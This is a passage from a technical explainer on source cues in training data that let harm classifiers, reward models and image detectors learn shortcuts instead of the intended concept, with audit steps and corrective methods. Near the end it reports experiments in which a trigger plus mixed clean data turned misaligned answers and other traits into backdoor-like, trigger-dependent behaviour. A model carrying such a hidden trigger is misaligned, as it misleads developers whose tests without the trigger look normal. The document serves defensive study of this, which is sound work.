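They retrained the network on this cohort three times. Its AUC, averaged over the 16 combinations, was between 0.77 and 0.79. The best classifier based on measured points on the skull scored 0.72, and the difference could be due to chance. So the scans contain some information about mutation, though much less than the original AUC of 0.927 suggested.

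Even this remainder might not all be biology. Matching can remove only recorded cues, and nobody recorded which of the three machines scanned each mouse. If a laboratory scanned its controls and mutants in separate sessions, the network could have learned the difference between sessions.

#### What leaving out a source can and cannot test

When Schuler and Schuler left out one study at a time, the network's average AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. The shortcut could explain this drop, but so could the fact that different mutations change the skull in different ways. In one study, on the gene *Shh*, the mutants had larger skulls than the controls, while in the others their skulls were smaller or about the same size. With the *Shh* study left out, the network scored no better than chance on it, and every simpler classifier failed too. Even a model that had learned only real effects could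 fail on a new mutation. Likewise, a guard model that had learned no shortcut could still fail on a new kind of jailbreak.

A good result on a held-out source can also be misleading. If every harmful collection comes from red-teamers, the classifier can learn the red-team style from the remaining collections and may do well on the held-out one by recognizing that style instead of harm. If the held-out source contains only attacks, a classifier that flags anything unfamiliar will catch all of them. Its false alarms would show up only on unfamiliar harmless prompts.

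Testing a model on a left-out study isn't always possible. Each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study, so leaving out a study removes every training example of its genes. Shuffling labels within each source has a related problem, because shuffling changes nothing when a source has only one label.

Schuler and Schuler recommend matching the test to the claim being made about a model. They recommend a random split to check whether it will work on new examples from the same contributors, comparisons within a source to check whether it detects the intended concept, and leaving out sources to check whether it will work on new sources.

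#### One source's style with the other label

The clearest test uses examples from the missing cells of the table. For a harm classifier, these are harmless requests in the style of red-teamers and harmful requests in the style of an instruction dataset. In the worked example, the classifier would wrongly give the harmless requests a 92% chance of being harmful and the harmful ones an 8% chance.

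Some cues are easy to swap without changing anything else, such as the refusal sentences added to harmful answers, the lettering on chest X-rays, and the box around a maths answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a similar method on preference models, comparing answers that differ in one feature at a time, such as length or jargon.

Swapping a whole style is harder. If a language model rewrites a red-team prompt as an ordinary instruction, the result will also reflect the model's own writing habits. A sensible control is to have the same model reword other prompts without changing their style and measure how much the classifier's scores shift.

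For reward models, the developer can also change the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question from maths problems generally changed the reward less than deleting steps from the solution. This suggests that the reward depends largely on the answer alone, which leaves more room for the writer's style to affect it. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a fuller test that scores each answer under a generic instruction, unrelated prompts, prompts of the same length and rewordings of the original. The rewordings show how much the score varies when the prompt's meaning stays the same.

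An audit can also compare the rewards given to answers from different writers. Malik and colleagues did this with eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on Tülu preference data favoured answers from Tülu models more than reward models trained on the Skywork dataset did, so the training data seems to contribute to the preference. The comparison didn't control for answer quality, but every reward model judged the same answers, so quality alone can't explain why the reward models disagreed.

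### An audit for a preference or refusal dataset

A developer could put these tests together as follows:

1. **List the sources.** For each prompt, record the collection it came from. For each answer, record the model or person who wrote it, any special instructions they had, and who or what assigned the label. Enter missing values as "undocumented" instead of dropping them, because a gap that is more common in one class also predicts the label.
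2. **Set limits in advance.** Schuler and Schuler give no threshold for when a link is too strong, so the developer has to choose one, preferably before seeing any results.
3. **Tabulate labels by source and by combinations of sources.** For refusal data, the label is whether the target reply is a refusal. For preference pairs, test how often the writers' names alone pick out the chosen answer.
4. **Look for cues in the content.** Train a source classifier within each class, run a baseline on style alone, and search for nameable patterns, keeping back some data to confirm them.
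5. **Collect examples for the empty cells.** These might be harmless requests written by the red-teamers, or pairs in which the weaker model gave the better answer. A hundred are enough to tell a 20% error rate from a 5% one, though not an 8% rate from a 5% one. Keep them out of training.
6. **Train the model and test it.** Report results for each source and for the examples from step 5. Leave out one source at a time wherever both classes remain in the training data.

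Some steps may not be worth doing for a small dataset. Steps 3 and 5 are the most useful, because the tables take almost no effort to make and the new examples test the model's behaviour directly.

#### When nobody recorded the source

Many public datasets are copies of copies, with no record of where each example came from. Matching examples to the original releases can sometimes recover the source. Vangala and colleagues did this for brain scans, to find out which images showed the same patient. They could trace only 12.6% of the test images in the main collection, but 95.5% of the images they traced came from patients who were also in the training set. As a check, they confirmed that none of the healthy images matched the original tumour dataset. For text, the equivalent is to search public collections for exact or nearly exact copies.

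If the examples came from language models, a classifier may be able to identify which model wrote each one. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) describes a classifier that could also detect when a text came from a model that wasn't in its training data, with AUCs between 0.971 and 0.993. A version based on word counts still worked well after text was translated into another language and back, but got worse after paraphrasing. A neural network version failed almost completely when another model had changed the text's style. The method therefore suits raw model output better than rewritten text.

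Guessed sources need care in a dataset that may be nested, because a classifier could group all the refusals together just because they are refusals. The table would then show a perfect link between "source" and label. It is safer to train the classifier on other texts whose writers are known, with both refusals and helpful answers from each writer. If the sources still can't be recovered, the developer can skip to step 5, because testing a model on harmless prompts in a red-team style doesn't require knowing where the training prompts came from. If the developer can't run that test, Schuler and Schuler advise reporting the gap and claiming only what a random split can measure, which is performance on more data of the same kind.

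## Building and correcting training data

When a dataset's sources predict its labels, the most direct repair is *crossing*, or collecting both classes from every source. Red-teamers would write harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the people who write ordinary instructions would also write some harmful requests. For preference data, the developer would add pairs in which the weaker model gave the better answer, or take both answers from one model, as in the self-generated pairs described earlier.

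Partial crossing already helps. Suppose a share m of each class comes from the other class's usual source, and a cue always reveals the source. The positive source's cue then appears in a fraction 1 − m of the positives and a fraction m of the negatives, so its likelihood ratio is

(1 − m) / m

In the worked example, the concept feature had a ratio of 9 and the cue a ratio of 99. The table shows how crossing changes the cue's ratio. The last column gives the probability that an example is positive if it has the concept but looks as if it came from the negative source.

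| Share from the other source (m) | Cue's ratio | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0% |
| 1% | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 19 | 32% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 69% |
| 50% | 1 | 90% |

When 10% of each class comes from the other class's usual source, the cue and the concept have equal influence on the classifier's output. Above 10%, the concept outweighs the cue. For the chatbot filter, with 13,000 prompts in each class, 10% means 1,300 harmless prompts from red-teamers and 1,300 harmful prompts from the writers of ordinary instructions.

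Collecting only harmless prompts from red-teamers reduces false alarms, and nobody has to write anything dangerous, but harmful prompts in the ordinary style can still get past the classifier. If red-teamers write 10% of the harmless prompts and all of the harmful ones, the ratio of their style's frequency among harmful prompts to its frequency among harmless ones falls from infinity to 10. But no harmful prompt in the training data has the ordinary style, so the classifier can still treat that style as proof that a request is safe.

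Trained models don't follow the formula exactly. Singh fine-tuned a small Llama model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the number of shared words pointed to the right label 99% of the time (m = 1%). The model scored 95.8% on test examples where this cue was right and 81.1% on a balanced test. If the cue was wrong in half of the balanced examples, the model got about 66% of those right, despite the cue's ratio of 99, probably because it had learned a good deal about meaning before fine-tuning. The same model did far worse with other cues.

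### Minimal edits

If a source lacks examples of one class, a developer can create them by editing examples of the other. For example, "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" becomes harmless if "my neighbour's" is changed to "my own". The edited prompt keeps the original's style, length and most of its topic, so these can't explain the change in label. Xue and colleagues used this kind of editing to create matched harmless prompts, which reduced over-refusal.

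If every prompt in both collections gets an edited twin with the opposite label, each source supplies the two classes equally and m is 50%. But every edited red-team prompt is harmless and every edited ordinary prompt is harmful, so a model that detects both a prompt's source and whether it was edited can get every label right without learning to identify harm. A table of labels by source would not show this problem. The developer can break the pattern by also making edits that leave the label unchanged, such as changing "the neighbour's door" to "the neighbour's window".

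### The same processing for both classes

A developer can also leave the mix of sources in each class unchanged and try to remove the cues that reveal an example's source. This means putting both classes through the same step, such as stripping all formatting, saving every image in one file format, or having one language model reword every prompt.

This works well for cues that the step fully overwrites. It works badly for writing style, since paraphrasing barely reduced the ability of Sun and colleagues' classifiers to identify the writer. Rewording can also change the content. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a paraphrase meant to alter only an answer's style may also alter its quality. A developer who rewords a dataset should therefore recheck a sample of the labels and retrain the source classifier to see how well it can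 still tell the sources apart.

### Reweighting

Reweighting changes neither the examples nor their number, only how much each counts in the loss. For an example with source s and label y, the weight is

w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator of each weight is how common that combination of source and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. With two equally common classes, two equally common sources and m = 10%, each usual combination makes up 45% of the data and each rare one 5%. The weights are 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 for the usual combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. After weighting, all four combinations count equally, so the source no longer predicts the label.

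Under nesting, the rare combinations have no examples to upweight. Each of the two remaining combinations makes up half of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Every example then has the same weight, so training proceeds as before. Weighting therefore could not have worked on the pooled attack datasets, where it was among the seven corrections that failed.

A little overlap makes the formula usable but unreliable. At m = 1%, a dataset of 26,000 prompts has 260 in the rare combinations, and these carry half of the total weight. A standard estimate of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 4m(1 − m) times the actual size, or about 1,030 prompts. A bound in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) contains the matching factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of examples in the majority group. This factor grows without limit as the overlap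 disappears. A large network may also memorise the 260 prompts, which brings their loss so close to zero that multiplying it by 50 has little effect.

### A test on detectors of AI-generated images

Image detectors are a good test of matching because researchers can change an image's compression and size without changing what it shows. In GenImage, a large benchmark, the real photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and they come in many sizes. The generated images are uncompressed, and each generator produces a single size.

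Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, first tested whether detectors relied on the compression. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of uncompressed photographs from another collection as real. For the same photographs, this rose to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The photographs had no generator traces for compression to hide, so the detector must have used compression as a sign that an image was real.

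They then built a matched training set. They used only photographs saved at one JPEG quality, 96, and compressed the generated images to the same quality. They also restricted the photographs to roughly the size of the generated images and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each kind of object. This cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. They trained detectors on one generator at a time, for three generators, and tested them on all eight:

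| Network | Original training data | Matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose by about 11 points with less than a quarter of the data. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the matched detectors were tested with every image compressed, which removed a cue that helps the original detectors. In a separate test with all images compressed at quality 95, detectors trained on the original data averaged 53.9% accuracy, close to guessing. Matching only the compression raised this to 67.2%.

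Accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on images from Wukong, another generator. Both generators produce images of the same size, so the original detectors had probably been using size to recognise Wukong's images.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. When the test images weren't compressed further, matching compression improved accuracy on other generators only marginally, so most of the 11-point gain must have come from matching size and content or from the new cropping method.

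#### Compressing only one class

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, show what happens when a processing step touches only one class. They trained three versions of a detector on 800 photographs and 800 generated images made to match them, and kept another 200 of each for testing. They then compressed test images by varying amounts and measured the average change in the predicted probability that an image was generated:

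| Compression during training | Change for real images | Change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random amounts for both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real images only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Compressing an image made the detectors more likely to assign it to whichever class had been compressed in training. Because all three versions used the same photographs and generated images, this is clean evidence that compression in training caused the effect. The usual robustness test, which compresses all test images equally and reports accuracy, would have given very similar results for the two faulty detectors, even though they made opposite errors.

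Random compression of both classes worked here because the photographs had never been compressed. Grommelt and colleagues point out that it works less well on photographs that are already JPEG files. Those photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once, and double compression leaves its own artifacts.

#### Generated images made from real ones

Later datasets match the content of real and generated images more closely. *REALIS* (2026), with 1.43 million images and 42 generators, derives the prompt for each generated image from a real one and filters both classes the same way. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) argues for training on completely aligned images. One way to make them is to pass a photograph through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a compact code and back. The output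 shows the same scene but carries the generator's traces, so it is in effect a minimal edit.

*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstructing photographs with an autoencoder gave the copies more fine detail than the originals, because the autoencoder put back detail that JPEG compression had removed. An existing detector caught 93% of the reconstructions, but far fewer once the researchers removed a small part of the finest detail. They corrected the mismatch by copying the finest detail from each photograph into its reconstruction and then blending the two images. Training on the corrected images improved results by 7.2% on pictures collected from the web.

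The drop in detection is ambiguous on its own, since some of the removed detail may have been real evidence of a generator, which the detector should learn. The improvement on pictures from the web is better evidence that the removed detail was mostly a shortcut. Using only one editing tool also has limits. According to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), reconstructions from a single source cover too few of the traces that different generators leave.

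### A test on reward models

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, tried to weaken the link between style and preference without first identifying the style. They reused the answers they already had, pairing them with the wrong prompts. For each prompt, they took its own chosen and rejected answers and the chosen and rejected answers to two other prompts, then labelled new pairs by two rules:

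- An answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt.
- Two answers to different prompts tie.

Suppose a strong model wrote every chosen answer and a weak model wrote every rejected one. The six answers form 15 pairs, nine of which compare the strong model with the weak one. The strong model wins three of these, loses two and ties four, which is 5 to 4 if a tie counts as half a win. If the reward model could detect only style, the best weight for style would be log(5/4), or 0.22, whereas the original pairs alone would push it towards infinity. In practice the reward model will soon learn to recognise off-topic answers, and then only the original pair and the ties affect the style weight. That gives 3 to 2 and a weight of 0.41.

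The added pairs greatly reduce the reward for style but don't remove it, because the original pairs are still in the data. This is weaker than Liu and colleagues' formal claim that style has no causal influence on the label in their data. Their filtering may have reduced this reward further, since they kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model judged badly.

They trained on 700,000 original pairs, or 2.4 million with the additions, and tested on RewardBench:

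| Section | Ordinary reward model | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Training chatbots with the new reward model also raised their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened their answers by about 29%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning got worse because style matters less in maths and code. Alternatively, the ordinary model's score may have been inflated. In RewardBench, boxed results give away the chosen maths answers, and a reward model that ignores format can't use that clue.

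These gains could come partly from learning relevance, or from training on more than three times as many pairs. Liu and colleagues got more direct evidence by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in training. They then added the same words to random answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model picked answers with these words disproportionately often, and the model trained with added pairs showed this bias much less.

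The rule that any answer to the prompt is better than an unrelated one is questionable for safety data. If someone asks for help with a crime, an unrelated soup recipe is a better reply than working instructions, but the rule marks the instructions as preferred. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected answers are still acceptable, but part of their data comes from a safety collection in which many rejected answers presumably aren't.

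#### Later versions

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found Liu and colleagues' pairs effective. Srivastava and colleagues retested them on UltraFeedback and compared them with their own method, Crome. In Crome, a language model edits an answer in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, making a poor answer better or a good one worse. Crome then adds ties by attaching pairs of answers to unrelated questions. The average RewardBench scores were:

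| Base model | Ordinary training | Liu and colleagues' pairs | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Liu and colleagues' pairs improved the 9-billion-parameter model by only 1.3 points here, compared with 3.5 in the original study, and its safety score fell from 77.5% to 74.7%. The safety score rose with a different type of reward model built on the same base. Crome's largest advantage was in safety, where it scored 87.1%.

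Crome's editing model writes both winning answers, by improving texts, and losing answers, by making texts worse. If the two are about equally common, its style doesn't predict the label. Some other methods lack this balance. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected answer, adding a superficial feature that reward models tend to score highly. This trains the reward model not to favor that feature, but it could also train it to give lower scores to anything that sounds like GPT-4o. *DynaCF* (2026) makes its variants only from the chosen answer, which carries the opposite risk. These risks may not matter in practice, but having the same model reword the other answer would be an easy precaution.

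*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on ties reduces a model's reliance on style. It analyses a simplified version of DPO in which two equally good answers differ only in style and each is labelled the winner half the time. If the model's implicit reward differs by g between them, training reduces its reliance on the difference with a force proportional to tanh(g/2). The force is zero when the two rewards are already equal, which means many ties have no effect. Choosing the ties with the largest reward gaps reduced reliance on style about as much as choosing at random, with fewer ties.

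### Removing source information

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and train the model so that its internal activations contain no information about the source. This can't work with complete nesting, because removing all information about the source also removes all information about the label. With partial overlap, the training can still remove some of the information about the concept, as happened with the pooled attack datasets.

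*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tested two corrections for length on reward models. The corrections improved accuracy where the better answer was shorter and often reduced it where the better answer was longer. Length is partly a shortcut and partly a sign of a fuller answer, and the corrections removed both.

Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change,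 so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have considered the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out such a substitution.

Singh tried a gentler method, which penalizes a model for representing the cue and the concept along the same direction. For the letter-case and shared-word cues, it raised both tested models' accuracy on data without the shortcut. It didn't help with the speaker prefix, which the models already represented separately from the concept. All four reported gains are exactly 10.0 points, an unlikely coincidence, so the size of the effect needs checking. The method also needs a set of examples in which cue and label are unrelated, which can't be drawn from a fully nested dataset.

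### Clean data that ties a behaviour to a cue

Adding good examples from a second source seems like the safest correction of all. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can backfire. They fine-tuned models on "poisoned" examples, which came from a source associated with some trait and all contained a trigger, such as a certain name. They then mixed in clean examples of the same task with neither the trigger nor the trait. The table shows how often the trait appeared in tests that included the trigger:

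| Trait | Poisoned data only | Clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading digits (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the trigger, the traits stayed rare. The clean data had made the behaviour depend on context.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't distinguish which one goes with the trait. The model attributes the trait mostly to the task, the more prominent feature, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. The clean examples show the task without the trait, so the model attributes the trait to the trigger instead. In the terms used here, the clean data created a provenance asymmetry, with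 the trigger as its source cue.

Their controls support this account. Training on the poisoned data alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Removing the names from all examples reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings. Clean data that resembled the poisoned task worked best, and general instruction data had little or no effect in most settings. But the regression model doesn't explain everything, since one language model learned to answer in German from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

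The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, all trained on purpose-built data, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training. The misalignment result is the smallest of the four, and it is based on each run's highest rate. But its trigger was a system prompt with explicit instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour. Developers use such prompts in training so that the behaviour won't appear without them, and in this experiment the prompt became a cue for it.

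Developers can weaken the link between the red-teamers' style and the label by adding harmless prompts in that style, as in the mixing formula, but adding harmless prompts in a different style strengthens it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising templates and other marks of a source before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this. Screening each dataset separately would miss the problem, since neither the poisoned nor the clean examples produced much of the trait alone. Tests of the finished model have to include prompts with each source's cues, because the models in these experiments behaved almost normally without the trigger.
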